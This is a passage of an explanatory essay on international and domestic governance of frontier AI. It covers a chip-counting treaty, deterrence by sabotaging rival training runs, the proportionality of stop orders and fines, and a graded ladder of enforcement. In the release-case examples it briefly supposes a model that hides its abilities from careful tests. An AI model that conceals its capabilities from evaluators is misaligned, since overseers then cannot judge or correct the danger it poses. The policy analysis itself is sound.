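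Uranium is also physical, so Iran would have to transport its 440 kilograms to get them to another country, and removing any from a site reduces the stock there. Someone can send a copy of a model's weights over the internet or carry it on a few hard drives, and the original stays in place.

AI also leaves less time to respond than uranium enrichment does. Iran took 21 months to raise its enrichment level from 4.5% to 60%. OpenAI took about seven months to go from its first model rated "High" for cyber capability, in February 2026, to one rated "Critical". If a dispute procedure took years, newer models would have replaced the ones in dispute before it ended.

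An AI agreement could reverse the Security Council veto, as the Iran nuclear deal did. Restrictions on selling chips to a violator could begin automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to stop them. The permanent members accepted this arrangement for Iran, but they would have to accept it for themselves for it to be useful against the leading AI states.

### A treaty that counts chips

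Specialised chips are probably the nearest thing AI has to uranium. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty based on counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with a coalition led by the United States and China.

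Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and every recent frontier model was trained with more. People could keep using existing models. Members would also have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and move it to a site that inspectors can monitor. They would outlaw certain research that would make training more efficient.

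The cluster limit looks extremely low, but simple arithmetic explains it. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. The time needed to reach the limit with 16 of them is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do it in three days. The treaty would therefore depend on finding large clusters, which is more realistic than finding every chip.

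The best argument for this plan is that inspectors can count chips and measure electricity before anyone trains a dangerous model. They don't have to agree on what counts as "meaningful help" with a weapon. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, so members could track new ones from the factory. Because the limits would bind everyone, no company or country would have to stop while its competitors continued.

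The political objection to the treaty is that it needs the United States, whose president has just refused to slow down, and China. A state can also stay out, since treaties do not bind non-members. The draft would nevertheless authorise members, as a last resort, to sabotage or even destroy a dangerous project in a country that had not joined. That clause would be very hard to defend legally, because a treaty between some states cannot override the UN Charter's ban on force.

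The main practical objection is that states could run secret projects. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but ran an illegal programme employing tens of thousands of people, which defectors exposed only around the end of the Cold War. That convention had no inspectors, while the draft provides for many and allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s uses only about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, so a state could hide one in an ordinary industrial area. Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold.

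The limit would weaken over time as researchers found ways to get more from the same computing power, so the draft also restricts research. Inspectors can count chips, but they have no comparable way to track research, so enforcing a ban on publishing and testing better training methods would require much more intrusive surveillance than the rest of the plan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can deter states from racing to build powerful AI, even without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals, those rivals will sabotage the project. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from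 racing ahead. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state could begin by spying on the rival's project and then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. To keep this under control, the plan calls for governments to explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and share enough information to avoid unnecessary attacks.

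The idea's main advantage is that nobody can veto it, so it could restrain the United States and China, which the Security Council cannot do. It also relies on each government's self-interest. Data centres for the largest training runs are hard to hide and easy to damage because they need so much power and cooling.

But deterrence works only if each side knows what will provoke an attack. A foreign government following this plan in November 2026 would have had to decide whether Anthropic's declaration about AI-accelerated research, a sentence in a share filing, justified sabotage. The threat would also discourage companies from being honest, since the easiest way to avoid becoming a target would be to disclose less.

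Mistakes would be likely too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers could confuse sabotage with a faulty chip. A government that blamed another country for a hardware failure and retaliated could start a war between nuclear powers.

A covert attack is less likely than an open one to escalate into war, but it sends a less clear message, and it deters nobody if the victim doesn't know it was attacked. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich uranium to much higher levels. The worm probably delayed Iran's nuclear program, but it did not persuade Iran to abandon it.

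Sabotage would usually be illegal as well. Without a treaty, a state that trains a very capable model has not necessarily broken any obligation, so an attack on its computers would not qualify as a countermeasure. Bombing them would be a use of force, which the UN Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. Fear of what a model might do in a few years is a weak basis for claiming self-defence.

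The treaty seems a better aim than sabotage, although only sabotage is available now. With an agreed limit, a state would know what it must not do, and inspectors would give other states better evidence before they responded. Deterrence would also be safer, because the threat would apply to a known limit. Until the treaty exists, the new channel between Washington and Beijing could at least let one government ask the other whether a failed training run was an accident.

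## Proportionality: how strong a response is justified

Lawyers use "proportionality" for two separate questions. The first is whether an official's order to stop a model is harsher than the risk justifies, and the second is whether a court's punishment of a company or manager is harsher than the fault justifies.

Stopping a model can be justified when punishing its managers is not, and vice versa. If the model in the release case had hidden its abilities from careful tests, an official could be right to stop it even though the managers had done nothing wrong. If the managers had knowingly released it without filters and finished the filters a week later, there would then be little reason to stop the model, but still good reason to punish them.

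### Whether a stop fits the risk

EU law has the clearest test for preventive measures. In 1988 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned certain hormones that farmers used to fatten livestock, and drug companies challenged the ban. The ruling, the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), set three conditions for banning an economic activity:

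1. **Suitable.** The ban must help to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. **Necessary.** If several measures would work, the authority must choose the least onerous.
3. **Balanced.** The disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

The companies argued that the ban would create a black market, that informing consumers would have been enough, and that the financial losses were excessive. The judges rejected all three arguments because they would overturn a policy of this kind only if it was manifestly inappropriate. The test is therefore easier for a legislature to pass than it sounds. Judges might examine an order against one developer more closely, since the European Commission would have evidence about a particular model.

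In the release case, a stop order is suitable if it keeps the model away from criminals, which it cannot do once the developer has published the weights. It is necessary only if a milder measure, such as limiting the model to vetted customers, would leave too much of the danger. Whether it is balanced depends on how much harm it would prevent compared with how much it would cause.

American law has no general test like this for stop orders, but judges sometimes reach a similar result. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked this "blanket moratorium" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). The department then issued a second moratorium to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling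 companies later went bankrupt.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, comes close to a necessity test but does not adopt one. The Secretary of Commerce would have to lift an order to the extent that the model no longer posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But apart from the repair opportunity described earlier, the Secretary could still issue an order when a fix was available.

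### Whether a penalty fits the fault

Article 49(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, quoted in *The Need For Proportionality*, forbids criminal penalties that are disproportionate to the offence. A 1989 ruling, described in Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, requires charges on businesses to be suitable, necessary and balanced.

In *The Queen, Ex Parte E. D. and F. Man (Sugar) Ltd* (1985), the Court of Justice held that the law may not punish a breach of an administrative duty as severely as a breach of the main obligation. A sugar trader had filed the paperwork for its export licences less than four hours late, and British officials had kept its whole deposit of about £1.67 million, as European rules automatically required. By the court's reasoning, a developer that reports an incident a day late should pay much less than one that releases a dangerous model. California's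 SB 53 has the same $1 million maximum for both, so a judge would have to make the distinction when setting the amount.

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The money was lawful, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The Supreme Court held that taking the whole sum would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence.

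A developer facing a $1 billion fine before anyone has been harmed would cite this case and call its own breach a paperwork offence. The government could fairly reply that Bajakajian deprived officials of information, whereas the early release exposed the public to $1 billion of expected harm. The company's size may also matter, because California courts consider a defendant's ability to pay. The $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson described earlier was less than 1% of the company's net worth.

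Daily fines also raise the question of whether a court should judge each day's fine or the total. In 2019 Colorado's highest court considered fines of $841,200 against a motel company that had gone without compulsory insurance for years. It held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines protects companies and that judges should assess each day's fine separately. On that approach, a fine of $1 million a day is easy to defend against a developer that gains $200 million from a three-month head start, because the gain is about $2.2 million a day. The US Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban protects companies. Its separate limits on punitive damages apply to private lawsuits.

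### Calculating when to stop a model

Suppose an agency tests new models for a dangerous ability that 1 in 100 of them has. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. So only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models, or 8.3%, are dangerous.

In general, if *b* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

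*p* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm and a stop would avert all of it. If a flagged model has an 8.3% chance of being dangerous, the expected benefit of stopping it is $833 million. If a stop costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day, a 45-day stop costs $450 million, which is less than the expected benefit. A 90-day stop costs $900 million, so it is justified only if new evidence makes the danger look more likely.

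The break-even point is 83 days, but it moves a long way when one input changes:

| Change | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Expected benefit of a stop | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | $833 million | 83 days |
| 1 in 1,000 models is dangerous | 0.9% | $89 million | 9 days |
| 1 in 10 models is dangerous | 50% | $5 billion | 500 days |
| The test catches 99% of dangerous models | 9.1% | $909 million | 91 days |
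| The test wrongly flags only 1% of safe models | 47.6% | $4.8 billion | 476 days |
| The harm would be $1 billion | 8.3% | $83 million | 8 days |
| The stop averts only half the harm | 8.3% | $417 million | 42 days |

Reducing false alarms matters far more for a flagged model than catching more of the dangerous models. Under the last row's assumptions, which could hold if a competitor sells a similar model, even the 45-day stop is too long.

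The agency can use the 45 days to run a second test. If the new test has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, a second flag raises the chance of danger to 45% and the break-even point to 450 days. A clear result lowers the chance to 1% and the break-even point to ten days, so the agency should lift the order. The second test would clear five out of six flagged models. Repeating the original test would be much less useful because it would probably produce the same errors.

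Without new evidence, each renewal can look worthwhile even as the total cost soon exceeds any benefit. On day 45, the first $450 million is already lost, and another 45 days would again cost $450 million against a benefit of $833 million. The same reasoning would apply on day 90 and day 135. The FRONTIER Act would require a new finding for each renewal, based on the facts at the time, but those facts could be the same as before. A better rule would require the official to show what the last period achieved and what the next one will add.

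The calculation also shows when a milder measure is better. Suppose limiting the model to vetted customers would cost $2 million a day and avert 90% of the harm. Over 45 days, this would cost $90 million and avert $750 million in harm. A full suspension would avert another $83 million but cost another $360 million, so the agency should restrict access instead.

Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. This doesn't show that officials are too cautious about stopping models in general, because a collection of harmful incidents would leave out needless stops of safe models.

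### Does a large enough catastrophe justify any measure?

If the possible harm is human extinction, the same arithmetic seems to permit almost anything. The argument has four premises:

1. An advanced AI model has some chance, however small, of causing human extinction.
2. The seriousness of a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm.
3. Extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost of any measure that would prevent it.
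4. A measure is justified whenever the expected harm it averts exceeds its cost.

Therefore any measure that would prevent the catastrophe is justified, however harsh.

If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, before counting future generations. Preventing a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction would then be worth $80 trillion, which is most of the world's annual output, and preventing even a one-in-a-million chance would be worth $80 billion.

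The smaller an estimated probability is, the less reliable it is. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but the expected harm is $80 billion in the first case and $80 million in the second. There are also tiny chances of large benefits, since the forbidden model might have helped to stop a pandemic. This objection is much weaker for the 8.3% in the example, which comes from a test with known error rates.

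*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when regulators overestimate a danger. It defines a "red line event" as one whose expected harm would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. As a remedy for overestimation, it proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates each one's likelihood and cost. The two groups then repeat the exercise and combine the results. The US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium through Atlanta.

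Suppose a regulator will intervene if the average expected loss for one kind of risk exceeds $1 billion. Nine scenarios average $400 million, then frightened underwriters estimate a tenth at $10 billion. The average jumps to $1.36 billion and the regulator intervenes. If there had been 99 earlier scenarios with the same average, the new estimate would have raised it only to $496 million. Overreaction is therefore more likely early on, as Carpenter and colleagues point out. But averaging would dilute a correct warning just as much as a mistaken one.

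Separating the groups helps only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the people writing the scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues assume this in the favourable version of their model but have not tested it. If both groups are too anxious, someone who ignores the exercise may do better. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that analysts who rely only on past events make the opposite error and miss disasters that have never happened. Separating the groups still seems useful for stop orders. The Commerce Department could have one team describe the danger and another, with no stake in the description, estimate its probability.

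Harsh measures can also cause disasters. In July 2013 a locomotive caught fire after its crew had parked an oil train above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions directed, but the engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Stopping an AI system can have similar side effects if a hospital or power company depends on it. The June 2026 suspension cut off cyber-defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find security flaws.

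When a measure could itself cause a catastrophe as large as the one it is meant to prevent, the comparison depends only on how likely each catastrophe is. Suppose bombing a data centre would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction but create a 1-in-500 chance of an equally deadly nuclear war. The bombing would double the danger, however much we value human survival.

Human rights law forbids some measures however their expected benefits and harms compare. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It never permits torture. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the campaign group Global Partners, bases AI red lines on human rights law, under which restrictions on rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The group wants to ban biometric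 mass surveillance, and its reasoning would also limit how closely a government could watch researchers to enforce a ban on AI development.

American free-speech law also limits licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that even if the First Amendment protects language models, a system of prior approval would give developers enough procedural safeguards. Whether it would depends on the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proof and that a judge must review the decision promptly, but an AI licence puts the burden on the developer. As with injunctions, a licence would be constitutionally safer if it depended on what a model can do rather than on the ideas in its answers.

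The cost of stopping a model also includes the benefits the public loses. If the model would have brought the public $5 million a day in better medicine and cheaper services, the cost in the example rises to $15 million a day and the break-even point falls from 83 days to 56. A ban would give up those benefits permanently, so it needs far stronger evidence than a pause.

These replies defeat the third and fourth premises. A tiny, unmeasured chance of extinction does not outweigh everything else. A measure is not justified if it creates a greater danger, violates a basic right or costs far more than a milder one that works almost as well. But the possible size of a catastrophe justifies expensive temporary measures when the evidence of danger is reasonably good.

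### Precaution when harm is irreversible

Waiting for certainty makes little sense if the harm would be permanent. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments agreed that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is the precautionary principle, which EU law also applies to health and consumer products.

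Suppose a further test will show within 30 days whether the flagged model is dangerous, and waiting for the result costs $300 million. If the developer publishes the model's weights immediately, it can't take them back, so the expected harm is the full $833 million and the developer should wait. If it offers the model only online, it can withdraw the model after 30 days. If a tenth of the harm could occur in that time, the expected harm from immediate release is only $83 million, and waiting would cost more than the harm it prevents.

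For bioweapons, online access may be just as irreversible, because a criminal who gets a complete method on the first day keeps it. The managers in the release case should therefore wait for their filters in either situation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It recommends a rapid response to contain urgent dangers with local effects, and, where the consequences are widespread and hard to reverse, that developers assess the risk before release and prepare to intervene afterwards.

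Precaution can also shift the burden of proof. Consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that authorities may, case by case, require the producer to prove that it is not. Authorities must also compare the consequences of acting and not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. An AI developer, like a licence applicant, should have to prove only that its safeguards work.

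The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), applies this reasoning to the whole industry. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so governments should set conservative limits, even though halting development for decades "might seem extreme". This is a good argument for an early limit but a weaker one for the treaty's ever tighter controls. If training methods kept improving, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to monitor would shrink by two-thirds each year, from 16 chips to less than one within three years. The treaty's limits on research are meant to prevent this, but a periodic review should assess whether the danger still justifies them.

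### A ladder of responses

China already has a form of graded enforcement. According to Perez, its regulators use warnings, public criticism and orders to correct a problem before they suspend a service. Company policies tend to be less definite. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one company's policy for mentioning removal of a model from the market "as a last resort" without specifying what would trigger the removal.

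A ladder for AI red lines could have six steps:

| Response | When it is justified | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Required fix | The danger is small or uncertain, and the developer can repair the model while people use it | An outside tester confirms the repair |
| Restricted access | The danger comes from particular users or abilities | The safeguards against them work |
| Suspension | The expected harm exceeds the cost, and restricted access would leave too much of it | The safeguards work, or the time limit passes without new evidence |
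| Fine and loss of profits | The developer broke a rule, with a larger fine for greater fault | The developer pays |
| Prison | A person knowingly or recklessly created a grave danger, or wilfully defied an order | The sentence ends |
| Dissolution | The company keeps knowingly crossing red lines despite fines, suspensions and new managers | Never |

The choice between a fix, restricted access and suspension should depend on the danger, while fault should determine the fine, whether anyone goes to prison and whether the company survives. A case can therefore call for a suspension, a fine or both.

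Here are four versions of the release case:

| Version | Danger | What the managers knew | Concealment | Self-reporting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ability: the model fools careful tests | High | Nothing until after release | None | The day they find out | Suspension until the filters work, with no fine |
| Borderline result: the score is just below the threshold, and basic filters already work | Low | That the result was uncertain | None | They publish the result | A fix by a deadline |
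| Original case: they read the report and release the model | High | Everything | None | None | Suspension, a fine larger than the gain, and loss of profits |
| Cover-up: they also delete the report and tell the regulator that the filters work | High | Everything | Yes | None | Suspension, a still larger fine, loss of profits, and prison for those responsible |

The suspension is the same in the three high-danger versions because the same model endangers the public in each. Concealment increases the penalty because it shows fault and makes the breach harder to detect. It can also prolong the suspension, since officials would need to check everything the company had told them. If the managers in the original case had reported themselves after two days, a smaller fine would be fair, but the company should still lose its profits from those days.

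The original case could also justify prison, but only if the legislature had already made a knowing release a crime. American law has no general crime of that kind. No version justifies dissolution, because a single release doesn't show that new managers would fail to correct the company.

### Paying to proceed

One complaint about graded responses is that companies will treat the milder penalties as fees for breaking the rules. An experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres gives this some support. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) had six of the centres charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare.

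A small fixed fine for releasing a model could have the same effect. The ladder avoids this problem because a company under suspension cannot sell the model until the safeguards work, even if it pays its fine. If the breach has already ended, only the fine can deter, so it must exceed the gain from the breach divided by the chance of being caught.

Delay is a more serious weakness. If a regulator must issue a warning, then a correction order and then a suspension, with 30 days for each, a developer could keep its three-month head start before anyone stopped it. The regulator must therefore be able to begin at any step. American aviation officials did this in March 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. They set no date for its return, and it flew again only after Boeing had changed the plane's software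 and regulators had approved the repairs and new pilot training.

### Punishing honest mistakes

Automatic responses prevent delay and make it harder for a powerful company to negotiate its way out of them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system of automatic responses based on the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. Each AI model used inside a company would get a score equal to its training compute multiplied by measures of its autonomy and its reach. A higher score would automatically require stronger safeguards, such as more audits or less access to tools.

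Gradual increases reduce the incentive to game the score. If suspension began at a score of 100, a developer at 101 could avoid it by lowering its score two points. If safeguards increased in small steps, the same reduction would barely change what the developer had to do. Mehta would still allow controls to be tightened immediately after a dangerous test result. The proposal is untested, and its measures of autonomy and reach would be easy to dispute.

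Automatic rules also become outdated. One frontier-company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Each automatic threshold should have an expiry date, so officials must justify it again to renew it.

The objection that automatic responses punish honest error holds for fines. In the stopping example, 11 out of 12 flagged models are safe, so an automatic fine would punish 11 innocent developers for each dangerous model. A court should establish what the developer did and knew before imposing a fine. The European Court of Justice considered a similar setting in *Louloudakis v Elliniko Dimosio* (2001), a case about Greek penalties on imported cars. It required penalties to fit the gravity of the breach and said officials should consider an offender's good faith where the rules had been hard to apply.

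Automatic restrictions are easier to defend because they are temporary and imply no guilt. They still cost an honest developer money, and fear of that loss could discourage testing. A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in an American federal court must normally put up security to compensate the defendant if the order proves wrong. An AI law could similarly compensate developers that ran every required test and whose models turned out to be safe. For every 12 flagged models in the example, fully compensating the developers of the 11 safe ones for 45-day stops would cost $4.95 billion, about half the $10 billion of harm averted by stopping the dangerous one. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for this compensation.
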